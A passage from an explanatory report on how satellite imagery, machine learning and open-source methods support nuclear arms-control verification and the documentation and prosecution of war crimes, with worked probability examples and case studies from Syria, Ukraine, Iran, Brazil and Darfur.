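Here a and b are complex numbers that record the strength and phase of the echo from the same pixel on two passes, b* is the complex conjugate of b, and the sums run over all pixels in the patch. Coherence is close to 1 if nothing has moved and falls towards 0 if something has disturbed the surface. A truck that has driven away can therefore still be detected from its tracks. Morić and Korda reproduce an analysis that revealed military vehicle tracks in fields near Yelnya, in Russia, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.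 Rain and growing plants also lower coherence, so the method works better on sand than on farmland.

Finally, an analyst looks at the flagged places, compares them with older pictures and other intelligence, and may have another satellite take a closer look. A government decides whether to raise the matter with the other side only after this review.

### Air-defence sites as a test case

The best-known published test dates from 2017, when Marcum, Davis and two colleagues at the University of Missouri used neural networks to look for surface-to-air missile sites in about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The software narrowed the search to about 135 square kilometres, which analysts then checked by eye. This took 42 minutes on average, compared with 60 hours for an unaided search, and both methods were about 90 percent accurate.

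The speed mattered because the sites are rare. In a 2020 follow-up study, Cannaday and colleagues from the same group counted only 16 in the area. Suppose software divided the area into tiles of one square kilometre, found all 16 sites and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the other tiles. It would produce about 900 false flags, and fewer than 2 percent of its flags would be right. Cannaday and colleagues reduced such errors by also training networks to find parts of a site, such as launch pads and missiles, and checking whether the parts were close together. The method cut the error rate by more than 85 percent and still found all 16 sites.

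Both studies covered the same part of China, so they are weak evidence of how well such software would work in Siberian forest or snow. Air-defence sites are also easier to spot than most weapons that a nuclear treaty would cover, because many have a distinctive ring of launch pads. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on mobile nuclear launchers.

Training images are scarce because few nuclear weapon systems exist and their owners hide many of them. Classifiers trained on small collections can learn to rely on irrelevant details. Researchers have long used a set of 1990s US radar images of military vehicles, and Chen and colleagues reported in 2016 that their network identified the vehicle correctly 99 percent of the time. But other researchers found that a classifier could often identify the vehicle from the surrounding ground, because each type had its own spot. Simulated images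 can fill some gaps, but a network may then learn the quirks of the simulation.

People discovered China's new missile silo fields, the most important open-source find of recent years. Hans Kristensen, Korda's colleague at the Federation of American Scientists, found an unknown Chinese missile training area by matching a short state television clip to satellite images. Some of the silos there were under inflatable domes, which kept out the desert weather and hid the work from satellites. In 2021 Korda and others searched for similar domes and found three fields with room for 320 new silos, more than double the number Russia operates. Software could now repeat such a search quickly, but somebody first had to realise that the domes were worth looking for.

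### Opening the hatch for a satellite

Satellites can count missile silos but cannot see inside closed ones. Morić, a physicist at Princeton, and Korda published a plan to get around this in November 2025, three months before New START expired. They want the United States and Russia to keep the treaty's limits, resume exchanging data and renew their promise not to obstruct satellites. Cooperative technical means would replace most visits by inspectors, so each state would have to show its weapons to the other's satellites, without obstructing those satellites.

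The inspecting state would choose a silo and name a time window for checking it. The host would open the lid while a satellite passed overhead, and analysts would compare the picture with the host's declaration of whether the silo was loaded or empty. The host could cover any equipment inside that was not subject to the treaty. The two sides would agree on how many silos each could ask to see per year.

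The pictures might not be good enough. A US Minuteman III missile is about 1.7 metres wide, so it would be five or six pixels across in a 30-centimetre commercial image. Morić and Korda show such an image of a submarine with open hatches and cannot tell whether the bumps in its tubes are missile canisters or protective seals. Government satellites take sharper pictures. In 2019 President Trump tweeted a secret photograph of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts worked out that its resolution was 10 centimetres or better. At 10 centimetres, a Minuteman would be about 17 pixels across.

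Morić and Korda think satellites of that quality could probably show whether a silo was loaded, in good weather and with the host country's help. The host could paint the missile's cover in a distinctive colour, light the inside of the silo or put radar reflectors in empty silos. A blind trial, in which analysts judge whether open silos are loaded without being told the answer, would be an obvious next step, but nobody appears to have published one.

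The plan covers some weapons much better than others.

| Weapon | What satellites could check | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles in silos | The number of silos, and whether an open one is loaded | The contents of silos that stay closed |
| Missiles on submarines | Submarines in port, and tubes with open hatches | Submarines at sea |
| Mobile launchers | Marked launchers on display at their base | Launchers on patrol |
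| Heavy bombers | Their number, type and location | Weapons stored inside them |
| Warheads on missiles | The number of re-entry vehicles on an uncovered missile | Whether each one is nuclear |
| Stored and short-range weapons | Building work and traffic at storage sites | The number of warheads, or the transfer of a few |

The main gap in satellite verification is counting warheads. The inspected country could take the nose off a missile so that a satellite could count the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. This would give an upper limit on the number of warheads, because a cone may be empty. Alternatively, a treaty could use a counting rule that assigns every missile of a given type the same number of warheads, whatever it really carries. New START did this for bombers, counting each as one warhead. Such a rule is easy to check, but the official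 total can be far from the real one.

Warheads in storage are even harder to verify, and New START did not limit them. Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 short-range nuclear weapons and the United States about 200. For stored warheads, the plan needs some inspectors, who would first visit sites that the host says contain no warheads. Satellites would then watch those sites for new construction. At sites that do hold warheads, the host would ban undeclared heavy traffic and might cover the roads with compacted sand so that trucks would leave tracks that radar could detect.

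Officials told the US Government Accountability Office that they largely expected to verify the next treaty with current methods, including inspections and satellites (*Nuclear Arms Control*, 2023). More intrusive devices, such as those that measure a warhead's radiation, could need another 5 to 10 years of development, according to HSToday's report on the same study. Even those would not solve every problem. Rakotoarimanga points out that some new hypersonic missiles can carry either a nuclear or an ordinary warhead (*Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, 2026). A software update can also change how a weapon works without changing anything a satellite could photograph.

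AI has a limited part in the plan. An algorithm would find, classify and count bombers in radar images of an air base taken day and night. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to read a code painted on each aircraft, and human inspectors would check that the bomber was at its declared base. Algorithms would also flag unusual ground disturbance at storage sites. Morić and Korda include a demonstration of software classifying aircraft and helicopters in radar images of Russia's Dyagilevo air base, but report no error rates. They do not propose letting AI judge whether a state has broken the agreement.

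The United States and the Soviet Union verified compliance with SALT II without inspectors, relying on satellites and other intelligence. They signed the treaty in 1979 and both kept to it until 1986, although the US Senate never approved it. Commercial satellite images now also make it possible to publish evidence of a violation without revealing what spy satellites can do, provided the companies and governments that control the images allow it.

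Morić and Korda say that joining would not be politically difficult, because no foreign inspectors would enter missile bases. That seems optimistic. When Russia suspended New START, President Putin complained that the United States was trying to get to Russia's nuclear facilities while seeking Russia's defeat, and a request to open a particular silo on a particular day could meet the same complaint. A state could also stage displays or manipulate images, although a large build-up would be much harder to hide than a small one. A refusal to cooperate would still be informative. Morić and Korda note that inspections rarely uncover violations directly and that a partner's unwillingness to cooperate or explain is a better warning sign.

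### The odds of catching a false declaration

The host would open only some silos, so the inspecting state has to rely on random sampling. In a hypothetical example, a country has 400 silos and declares whether each one is loaded. Ten of the declarations are false, and each year the inspecting state picks 40 silos at random for the host to open.

The cheating succeeds only if all ten false silos are among the 360 that stay closed. The first has a 360 in 400 chance of staying closed. If it does, the second has a 359 in 399 chance, and so on. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

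P = 1 − (360/400 × 359/399 × … × 351/391) ≈ 65.6%

The approximation 1 − 0.9¹⁰ also gives about 65 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the number of silos opened and the number of false declarations. The first row uses 18 because New START allowed 18 inspections a year, although those inspections also covered other kinds of site.

| Silos opened | 1 false declaration | 10 false declarations | 40 false declarations |
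|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 4.5% | 37% | 86% |
| 40 | 10% | 66% | 99% |
| 100 | 25% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling suits Krass's standard. Opening 40 silos would probably miss a single hidden missile, which hardly matters, but would almost certainly reveal cheating if 40 missiles were hidden. If the same ten declarations stayed false and the inspecting state drew a fresh sample the next year, the chance of catching at least one over the two years would rise to 88 percent.

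These odds assume that the inspecting state chooses the silos, that the host cannot change them in time, and that analysts always read the pictures correctly. If analysts recognised a false declaration only 80 percent of the time, the chance of catching at least one of the ten false declarations in the first year would fall from 66 to about 57 percent. False accusations are more dangerous. If analysts wrongly saw a violation in 1 percent of correctly declared silos, a country that never cheated would have a one in three chance of being falsely accused at least once each year. The two sides would need a rule for rechecking, such as reopening the silo for another satellite.

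### Cameras in nuclear plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear sites from the inside. Under safeguards agreements, its inspectors check that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. The agency also installs cameras in tamper-resistant housings at places such as spent-fuel ponds to take pictures at set intervals. A camera that takes one picture every ten minutes produces more than 52,000 a year, nearly all of which show nothing of interest.

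Inspectors have long used software to sort surveillance pictures from nuclear facilities. A reviewer marks an area, such as the hatch through which fuel leaves, and the program picks out the pictures in which that area changes. The inspector then compares the movements with the operator's declaration. If the operator declared three transfers of spent fuel in March and the pictures show four, the inspector's agency asks for an explanation. This simple change detection is in routine use, but it also picks out every worker who walks past and every change in the lighting.

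Object recognition is meant to cut out these irrelevant pictures. The IAEA and national laboratories have trained neural networks to recognise particular items, such as the heavy casks that carry spent fuel, so that an inspector could view only the pictures that show them. Work published up to the early 2020s described development and tests. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, has since written that the agency is "increasingly using AI" to analyse surveillance data, but does not say which functions inspectors use routinely. There seem to be no published error rates from routine use. The number of relevant pictures the program misses matters most, because an inspector who sees only the selected ones cannot notice what was left out.

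The cameras also depend on the host country's consent. Iran stopped giving the agency access to some recordings in 2021 and removed 27 of the agency's cameras in 2022, which left gaps in the record that image software cannot fill.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but its organisation in Vienna (the CTBTO) already runs a worldwide network of sensors. Seismometers record shaking in the ground, underwater microphones monitor the oceans, and low-frequency sound detectors monitor the atmosphere. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. The network identified North Korea's nuclear tests, including the first, in 2006, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. According to the Stimson Center, the network's data also support tsunami warnings in 20 countries.

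This work has relied heavily on automated analysis for decades. At each station, software looks for a sudden rise in the signal compared with the recent background. A second program takes the arrival times from all the stations and searches for a place and time that would explain them. It produces a first list of events within a couple of hours and more complete lists later. Human analysts then correct the locations, delete false events and add missed ones before publishing a reviewed bulletin.

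Most of the events are earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in all directions, so its shear and surface waves are weak relative to its compression waves. An earthquake's slipping fault produces stronger shear and surface waves. An event many kilometres underground cannot be a test, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. The organisation uses such measurements to screen out natural events, but leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

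A newer program, NET-VISA, uses Bayesian statistics to match signals to events. It starts from how often events occur in each region and how likely each station is to detect them, and looks for the set of events that best explains both the signals that arrived and those that did not. If a nearby station that should have recorded an explosion recorded nothing, the program lowers the probability that the explosion happened. Arora, Russell and Sudderth reported in 2013 that it missed about 60 percent fewer events than the program then in operation. CTBTO analysts have used it since 2018 to suggest events that the main program overlooked, and Le Bras and colleagues reported in 2021 that it was being evaluated as a replacement for the main program.

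Very small nuclear explosions remain hard to detect because their signals can disappear among those of mining blasts and small earthquakes. The Arms Control Association reports that US and Chinese officials met quietly in 2026 to discuss US allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing. Seismic data may not settle a dispute over a very small explosion, and the two governments would then have to agree on a visit or another way to check.

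### False alarms and retaliatory forces

A false flag on a road contract wastes a few days of auditors' time, but a false alarm between nuclear powers could do far more damage, particularly if nobody can explain why the software raised it. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five US missiles in flight. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted that the United States would start a war with so few and reported it as a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellite's sensors. Petrov could reason about the warning because it was a simple claim about missiles. He would have had much less to reason about if the system had given him a score of 0.93 for "anomalous activity" at a storage site.

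Verification usually leaves more time than early warning, and governments should use that time. Analysts can ask for the underlying images, check them with a different sensor and question the other side before anyone makes an accusation. New START had a commission for such questions, and Morić and Korda want a successor to it. Without a treaty, there is no agreed channel for raising an alarm from a satellite, so officials may take it straight into military planning.

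Better monitoring could also make weapons easier to attack. Countries put missiles on trucks and submarines so that some would survive a surprise attack and could be fired in return. A satellite network that could follow every launcher would verify how many there are, but it would also give an attacker their locations. The Stimson Center warns that future quantum sensors could similarly make launchers and submarines easier to find. A state that feared losing its missiles in a first strike might build more of them or plan to fire them earlier in a crisis. China has particular reason to worry because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia, and fewer of its weapons might survive an attack.

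Morić and Korda's design reduces this risk for mobile launchers. The host would display them only at their bases and could remove or cover the markings before they left on patrol. A few displays a year would confirm roughly how many launchers a country has without showing where they go afterwards. But Morić and Korda also look forward to near-continuous satellite coverage, which would make verification easier and hiding a launcher harder. A treaty can do little about that, since states will build such satellites for military reasons whether or not they have agreed to limit any weapons.

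## Finding and preserving evidence of war crimes

War crimes investigators rarely get access from a host government. The army or armed group under suspicion usually controls the place where people died, so investigators work with the material they can obtain: phone videos, social media posts, satellite images and, if a regime falls, its files. There is far more of this material than people can watch or read, and most of the AI in this field helps investigators decide where to look first.

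Suppose a woman in a besieged town films a metal canister in her street and posts the clip to a local Telegram channel. Before the clip can serve as evidence, someone has to save it, find it among millions of others, and establish where and when she filmed it.

### Saving the clip

The clip may not stay online for long. The woman may delete it out of fear, the channel may close, or the platform may remove it for showing violence. YouTube took down thousands of videos from Syria in 2017 after it began using machine learning to find extremist content. Groups such as Mnemonic, the Berlin organisation that runs the Syrian Archive, therefore copy material soon after it appears.

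A program checks a list of channels at regular intervals and downloads anything new. It needs to keep each post's metadata as well as the video, because platforms often strip out the time and location that the phone recorded in the original file. A Telegram post's metadata can include user IDs, the chat ID and the full timestamp, according to iMEdD, a Greek journalism organisation.

The program then computes a hash, a short string that works as the file's fingerprint. The widely used SHA-256 function turns a file of any length into 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single pixel gives a completely different one. If a defence lawyer later suggests that someone edited the clip, the archive can compute the hash again and compare it with the original. The comparison is convincing only if an outsider holds a copy of the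 original hash, because someone inside the archive could otherwise replace both the clip and its hash. A matching hash also can't show whether the clip was staged or edited before the archive collected it.

Hashes form part of the chain of custody, which courts expect investigators to document to a high standard. Reuters Institute's *How Bellingcat collects, verifies and archives digital evidence of war crimes* says that the open-source investigation group Bellingcat took archiving more seriously once its staff realised that they were often the first to find such evidence and the only ones saving it. The group then developed a method with the Global Legal Action Network (GLAN), a group of lawyers, while investigating air strikes in Yemen. GLAN and Bellingcat (2022) say they wanted the method to be robust but practical. Practicality matters because extra paperwork for one clip leaves investigators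 less time for others.

### Grouping the copies

By evening, 30 other channels have reposted the clip, some with their own logo on it. SHA-256 gives each altered copy an unrelated hash. A perceptual hash, in contrast, stays nearly the same as long as the picture looks nearly the same. In one simple version, software shrinks a frame to a grid of grey squares, nine across and eight down, and records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. That makes eight comparisons in each of eight rows, or 64 bits. The distance between two frames is the number of bits that differ:

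d = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

A small logo changes only a few bits, whereas two unrelated frames differ in about 32.

| Change to the video | SHA-256 | Perceptual hash |
|---|---|---|
| None | Identical | Identical |
| Compression by a platform | Completely different | Nearly identical |
| Small logo in a corner | Completely different | Usually close |
| Mirroring or heavy cropping | Completely different | Usually far apart |
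| Removal of one small object | Completely different | Often identical |

An archive needs both kinds of hash because, as the last row shows, a perceptual hash finds copies but is nearly useless for detecting a careful edit.

Large archives also make accidental matches common. If the program treats two frames as copies when the distance between their hashes is 10 or less, two random hashes will match about once in 100 million comparisons. But 3 million videos make 4.5 trillion pairs, so comparing one frame from each would produce about 45,000 accidental matches. Real frames would produce more, because many show a similar sky or a black screen. Requiring several frames in a row to match removes most of these errors.

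The archive should group copies of the same video without deleting any, because the earliest copy may lead to the person who filmed it, and a longer version may include a street sign that could help show where it was filmed.

### Training a detector to find a bomb

The artist Adam Harvey recounts that his project VFRAME began in 2017 to find out whether computer vision could search the Syrian Archive. More than a million videos were waiting for review, according to a page for a 2018 talk at the Berlin conference re:publica.

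VFRAME's detectors are convolutional networks, like those that look for missile sites in satellite images. The software takes frames from a video, draws rectangles around possible objects, and gives each a label and a score between 0 and 1. During training, it compares its rectangles with ones that people have drawn around the munition. A common measure of how well they agree is

IoU = area that both rectangles share / total area that they cover

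The training program adjusts the network's weights to improve the overlap and correct wrong labels. An operator then chooses the minimum score for flagging a frame. With a lower cut-off, the detector finds more half-buried canisters but also flags more drainpipes.

In 2022 VFRAME and Mnemonic used a detector to search the Syrian Archive's videos for the RBK-250, a Soviet-designed bomb that opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs. The archive held over 3 million videos, with about 10 billion frames, and the detector found the RBK-250 in more than 1,000 of them, according to the Austrian arts organisation Ars Electronica.

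That is about one video in 3,000. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1 percent of the other videos would therefore produce 3,000 false flags, and three flags in four would be wrong. People would still have only 4,000 videos to check instead of 3 million. The number of bombs found does not show how many the detector missed. A random sample of the unflagged videos would have to be enormous to contain even a few bombs, so a better test would run the detector on videos in which people had already found a bomb without it.

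A confirmed match proves only that the munition is in the picture. Neither Syria nor Russia has joined the treaty that bans cluster munitions, so investigators usually also need to show that an attack targeted civilians or failed to distinguish them from soldiers.

### Making pictures of rare weapons

Software that detects weapons in images usually needs thousands of labelled training pictures, and many weapons rarely appear in public photographs. *Objects of violence* (2020) describes this problem for the Triple-Chaser, a tear-gas canister that human rights investigators wanted to find in protest footage.

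VFRAME makes the missing pictures of munitions. It used photogrammetry, which builds a 3D model from many overlapping photographs, to scan a real 9N235, a small submunition that often appears in footage from Ukraine. Rendering software can then place such a model in thousands of scenes with different light, camera angles, rust and mud. Because the software placed the object, it can also draw the correct rectangle around it automatically, which saves weeks of tedious work. The project also 3D-printed harmless replicas, which people can photograph in real rubble.

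A network trained on synthetic images can learn the quirks of the rendering instead of the shape of the weapon, as can happen with simulated radar images of military vehicles. Making the images more realistic does not reliably fix this. Mital, Malzard and colleagues write in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) that it remains unclear whether more realistic or more abstract images train a detector better. The only convincing test is to run the detector on real photographs left out of training, and for a rare weapon there may be only a few dozen.

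New weapons are even harder to detect. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum warn in *AI for Open Source Investigation* that classifiers perform poorly on a novel drone because there are few examples of it and it may not resemble earlier models. But once somebody has identified the weapon, an archive can run a new detector over old footage, which is another reason to keep videos that nobody found interesting at the time.

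### Reading what people say and post

If the woman speaks in her clip, speech recognition software can turn her words into text. It converts the sound into a chart of how loud each frequency is at each moment, and a neural network uses the chart to predict the words one after another. Translation software then produces a version that foreign investigators can search.

Both kinds of software can produce made-up content. Koenecke and colleagues reported in 2024 that OpenAI's Whisper had inserted phrases that nobody said in about 1 percent of the recordings they tested, and that this happened more often with speakers who paused for longer. Videos of air strikes often have long stretches without speech. Newer systems may well do better, but someone who speaks the dialect should listen to any sentence that an investigation relies on.

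The message posted with a video is often easier to search than the video itself. Keywords help, but people under fire don't write like investigators. Ukrainians often call a strike an "arrival", so a search for "explosion" misses some attacks and a search for "arrival" finds train timetables. A text classifier can use the surrounding words. It typically breaks a post into fragments, represents them as numbers and combines them into a score z, which it converts into a probability:

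p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Bellingcat's *How to Use AI to Help Find Civilian Harm* (2026) presents a model that ranks Telegram posts by how likely they are to contain an incident of civilian harm. Bellingcat tested it during a project in which staff and volunteers collected and geolocated more than 2,500 such incidents in Ukraine between February 2022 and September 2025. Observatorio Global UDLAP, at a Mexican university, explains in its summary of the guide that the model only sets the order in which people read the posts, and that people still verify each incident.

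Ranking suits a small team because its members can start at the top and stop when they run out of time. But they won't read reports of harm that the model ranks too low, and a model trained on incidents volunteers had already found might keep ranking the same kinds of incident highest.

Nyman, Busse and colleagues (2019), of the company Hala Systems, measured the benefits of an earlier system. They built a detector of air-strike reports on Facebook, Telegram and Twitter to support Sentry, which warned Syrian civilians of approaching strikes. It reduced the average time researchers spent by 50 to 80 percent and had an F1 score of 0.96 on new data. F1 combines precision (P) and recall (R):

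F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

At 0.96, neither can be lower than 0.92, though precision would fall in a feed where air-strike reports were rarer than in the test.

Large language models could also do this sorting without specially labelled posts. Torres Sepulveda and Yolum advise investigators to limit generative AI mostly to experiments, because it can give different answers to the same question, so its results can't be reliably reproduced. This is a strong objection to letting a chatbot decide what a video shows, but a weaker one to letting it suggest what to read next, since a person can check the suggested material directly.

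### Establishing where and when

People do most of the next stage. To work out where the clip was filmed, an investigator looks for features that are also visible from above, such as a minaret, a bend in the road or an odd gap between two roofs, and searches satellite images for the same arrangement. A second person should repeat the search without knowing the first person's answer.

The time of posting gives the latest possible time of filming. Satellite images can narrow the range. If a crater is missing from Monday's image and present in Thursday's, the explosion happened in between. Shadows help with the hour:

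height of the sun in degrees = arctan(height of object / length of its shadow)

If a 6-metre lamp post casts an 8-metre shadow, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon. On most days when the sun gets that high, it does so once in the morning and once in the afternoon, so the investigator also measures the shadow's direction. Estimating the time this way requires a rough date, because the sun's path changes through the year.

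Verifying a single clip takes hours, so sorting the footage matters a lot. Bellingcat had a core team of almost 30 people and relied heavily on volunteers when Scientific American published *How Bellingcat Investigators Verified the Brutal Use of Cluster Munitions in Ukraine*. Fabricated videos will slow this work.

### What reviewers have to watch

Reviewers who watch killings on a screen can suffer psychological harm, often called vicarious trauma. Feinstein, Audet and Waknine reported in 2014 that, among journalists who handled violent footage from the public, frequent exposure was more distressing than long exposure.

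That finding supports some simple uses of software. Software can group copies of a video so that nobody has to watch the same execution 30 times. A detector can point a reviewer to the four seconds that show a munition, and other tools can blur bodies or mute screams until someone needs the detail. Ranking posts by their text lets an investigator avoid opening many irrelevant videos.

Software that filters out harmless videos leaves a queue with a higher share of violent ones. If managers then make each reviewer check more clips, reviewers could see more violence per day than before. People also have to watch violent footage to label training data. Nobody seems to have measured whether sorting software improves investigators' mental health, so this benefit is plausible but unproven.

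### Missing footage from a raid in Rio

Human Rights Watch's *Machine-Enabled Forensics* (2026) is one of the most detailed accounts of AI in such an investigation, though it concerns a police raid in Brazil rather than a war. On 28 October 2025 police entered two poor neighbourhoods of Rio de Janeiro in an operation that left 122 people dead, five of them police officers. Human Rights Watch analysed the prosecutors' files, which included body-camera footage from nearly 500 officers. The paper gives the length of the footage as 4,400 hours in one place and nearly 4,000 in another, which is about half a year of continuous viewing in either case.

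Software lined up the recordings in time, mapped officers' positions and scanned for gunshots and signs of tampering. One model checked for recordings that continued with the lens covered. One officer struggled with the lock on someone's home, got the door open, then took off his camera and left it outside for over an hour. The model missed this because the camera still had a clear picture. The team then trained a second model to find scenes that stayed the same for a long time.

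Human Rights Watch documented more than 250 obstructions, often during arrests, shoot-outs or entries into homes. None of the footage it reviewed showed a killing, and only 23 percent of officers wore cameras. The software was therefore most useful for showing where evidence should have existed. Prosecutors charged one officer with tampering after footage showed him covering his lens.

### The school in Minab

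On 28 February 2026, the first day of joint US and Israeli strikes on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab, next to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The attack killed more than 100 children, according to Amnesty International.

The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026) describes how eight people at Human Rights Watch spent a week on the Minab case. They verified videos and photographs of the aftermath, the rescue work and the funerals, and compared new satellite images with others from the past 25 years. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that an image from 4 March showed at least eight impact sites in the compound. The Independent calls AI essential to the team's operations but describes no use of it in this investigation. The team did use AI to analyse nearly 40,000 posts, too many to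 read by hand, for a two-year study of civilian killings in Burkina Faso. In Minab, by contrast, reliable material was scarce, and Iranian restrictions made it dangerous for witnesses to speak.

In a separate investigation, Amnesty International (2026) examined more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, with help from a forensic pathologist. It interviewed three people outside Iran who knew the town or the school, but could not speak directly to witnesses or victims' families.

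Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) recounts that the first official finding on responsibility came from a US military inquiry. The New York Times reported on 11 March that the inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk strike on the school and had traced the strike to outdated targeting data. Outsiders had established much of what the missiles hit, but they could not see the target list. The old satellite images can still help show whether the people who chose the target should have known that it included a school.

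### Syria's security files

After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, fighters and civilians entered its security offices, and some took papers. Enab Baladi's *Assad’s prisons archive at risk of being lost* reports that nobody knew how many records had disappeared or been damaged. Documents that changed hands without a note of where they came from also became harder to use in court.

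The Syria Justice and Accountability Centre (SJAC) preserved and digitised more than 700,000 government documents from prisons and from military and intelligence sites. SJAC's *The Assad Government Documents* (2025) says the team hopes to analyse them in its Bayanat database over the coming years. A scan is only an image, so someone must still record who wrote each page, when, and whom it names. Software can read much printed Arabic, extract names and dates, and link them, as in the checks on officials' wealth. Handwriting, stamps and common names make mistakes likely, and a wrong link could lead to a family being wrongly told that a relative is dead.

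A second collection, of more than 134,000 security and intelligence records, reached journalists through the German broadcaster NDR. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) says that it and its partners found over 10,000 killings documented in the files. ICIJ's data team produced one of the main counts without AI. According to ICIJ, the team mapped the file paths of the photographs, put the Arabic folder names in a spreadsheet, translated them and picked out those labelled "detainee". This gave more than 33,000 photographs, which is not a count of victims because some folders covered more than a dozen detainee numbers.

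Documents are most useful alongside other evidence. Reuters discovered that Assad's government had moved thousands of bodies from a mass grave at Qutayfah to a secret site in the desert near Dhumair by speaking to 13 people with direct knowledge, reviewing official documents and analysing hundreds of satellite images (RNZ, 2025). Trucks had carried the bodies four nights a week for nearly two years, L'Orient Today reports. Satellite images could show digging at both sites, but a forensic soil scientist who helped with the case said only soil samples could prove that earth from the first grave had reached the second, according to the James Hutton Institute's *How the Hutton’s Centre for Forensic Soil Science contributed to the identification*.

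In this case the findings reached people who could act on them, because the government under investigation had lost the war. The Media Line's *Syrian Authorities Secure Desert Site Used To Conceal Mass Graves Under Assad* reports that the new government sent troops to guard the site and opened a criminal investigation, and that prosecutors began comparing names from seized documents with those of possible participants.

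### Watching Darfur from orbit

In Sudan, the suspected perpetrators still controlled the area. On 26 October 2025 the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group at war with Sudan's army, captured El Fasher, the army's last big stronghold in Darfur. Within days, Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab reported that satellite images showed discoloured ground and objects the size of human bodies that had not been there before. It later counted about 150 clusters of such objects. Dozens of the clusters disappeared over the following weeks, and disturbed earth appeared nearby.

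A person lying down is five or six pixels long in a satellite image with 30-centimetre resolution. That is too few to tell a body from a rolled-up carpet, so the analysts relied on changes between dates, the position of vehicles and reports from the ground. People did most of this work. Videos showed details too small to see in the satellite images. In one, which Bellingcat (2025) geolocated to a place outside the city, an RSF commander fires at what appear to be ten unarmed men sitting on the ground.

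Automated fire detection can cover larger areas. NASA publishes a map of hot spots detected by its satellites, usually within hours. A burning village can appear on the map, but so can a fire set to clear a field. *Conflict Monitoring in Data-Scarce Environments* (Macguire, 2026) describes training for investigators in the Sahel and Sudan that combines hot spot data with satellite images and ACLED, a database of conflict events. Satellite images and hot spots don't show who gave an order, and satellites can't see the many killings that happen indoors.

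### What never reaches the archive

The number of videos from a place depends heavily on its phones and networks. According to Geopolitical Monitor, locally reported events in one body of research averaged around 30 unique sources each, and some in Gaza had more than 100. But an alleged chemical attack on Aqirbat, Syria, in 2016 left barely any public record, although its reported death toll was among the war's highest. Islamic State controlled the town and restricted phones, and residents still feared reprisals years later.

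Governments can also stop evidence from getting out by cutting the internet. During Iran's blackout in 2026, Bellingcat released a tool that uses the EU's Sentinel satellites to map damage in Iran and the Gulf. The sharpest free Sentinel images have pixels about 10 metres wide, enough to detect a flattened building but not a body. Williams (2026), in *EU Satellite Imagery Delayed Over Gaza and Parts of West Bank*, found that Sentinel images of those areas were appearing 24 hours behind schedule.

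There are also gaps in language coverage. A classifier trained on Ukrainian and Russian posts would be of little use for Masalit or Zaghawa, two languages of Darfur with very little text online. The University of Maryland's *When the Feed Becomes the Front Line* reports that Cody Buntain, whose research uses AI to interpret conflict imagery, works with Red Cross and Red Crescent staff to learn what skewed data leave out. Better software cannot replace this work because a model cannot rank posts that nobody wrote.

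Some crimes also leave few images. Torturers and rapists usually act out of sight, and a photo of starvation may show only an empty shelf. Investigators may then have to rely on survivors, medical records or business data. Context's *Ukraine conflict* reports that the non-profit Global Rights Compliance used publicly available information to examine Russia's seizure of Ukrainian grain elevators and transport links, as part of a case that Russia had deliberately denied civilians food.

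Bellingcat's collection has similar limits. Attacks hit more than 1,100 residential buildings in the incidents it verified in Ukraine, but Bellingcat (2026) describes the whole set as a snapshot of the harm. Statisticians can sometimes estimate what such lists miss by comparing two of them. If the lists are independent,

total ≈ (deaths on list A × deaths on list B) / deaths on both

If one group lists 200 deaths, another lists 150, and 60 are on both lists, the estimated total is 500, which leaves 210 deaths on neither list. But if both groups relied on the same videos, their lists would overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate would be too low.

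In 2022 the UN human rights office used more elaborate versions of this method to estimate that about 307,000 civilians had died in the first ten years of Syria's war. Only about 143,000 of those deaths were individually recorded, even though Syrians had filmed the war more thoroughly than almost any before it.

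## Tying a crime to a commander and proving it in court

A court can be certain that soldiers murdered civilians and still acquit their general. The general was probably miles away, so prosecutors have to connect the killings to what happened at headquarters. Wells (2025) notes in *Battlefield Evidence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Warfare* that lawyers commonly call this link the hardest thing to prove in international trials. Proving it usually depends on the perpetrators' own documents, which are less likely to be online than footage of the crime. The Nuremberg prosecutors had hundreds of tons of files because the Allies had occupied Germany. Investigators rarely have that advantage now, although the fall of Assad's government gave them something like it in Syria.

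### What prosecutors must prove about a commander

A commander who orders a crime is liable for the order. Command responsibility covers commanders who gave no such order, or whose order nobody can prove. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, sets out the rule. For a military commander, prosecutors must prove that

1. the commander had effective control over the forces that committed the crimes,
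2. the commander knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that they were committing crimes or about to, and
3. the commander failed to take necessary and reasonable steps to prevent the crimes, punish them or report them to the authorities.

Civilian superiors such as ministers have more protection than military commanders. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, according to the text in the University of Nottingham's *Superior / subordinate relationship (military)*. Not having asked what the troops were doing is therefore a better defence for a minister than for a colonel.

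The treaty also says the crimes must be "a result of" the failure to control the forces (Public.Law, *Rome Statute*). Lawyers disagree about whether prosecutors must therefore prove that the failure caused the crimes. A comment on the ICC Forum argues that they need not. One difficulty with requiring such proof is that failing to punish a crime cannot have caused that crime.

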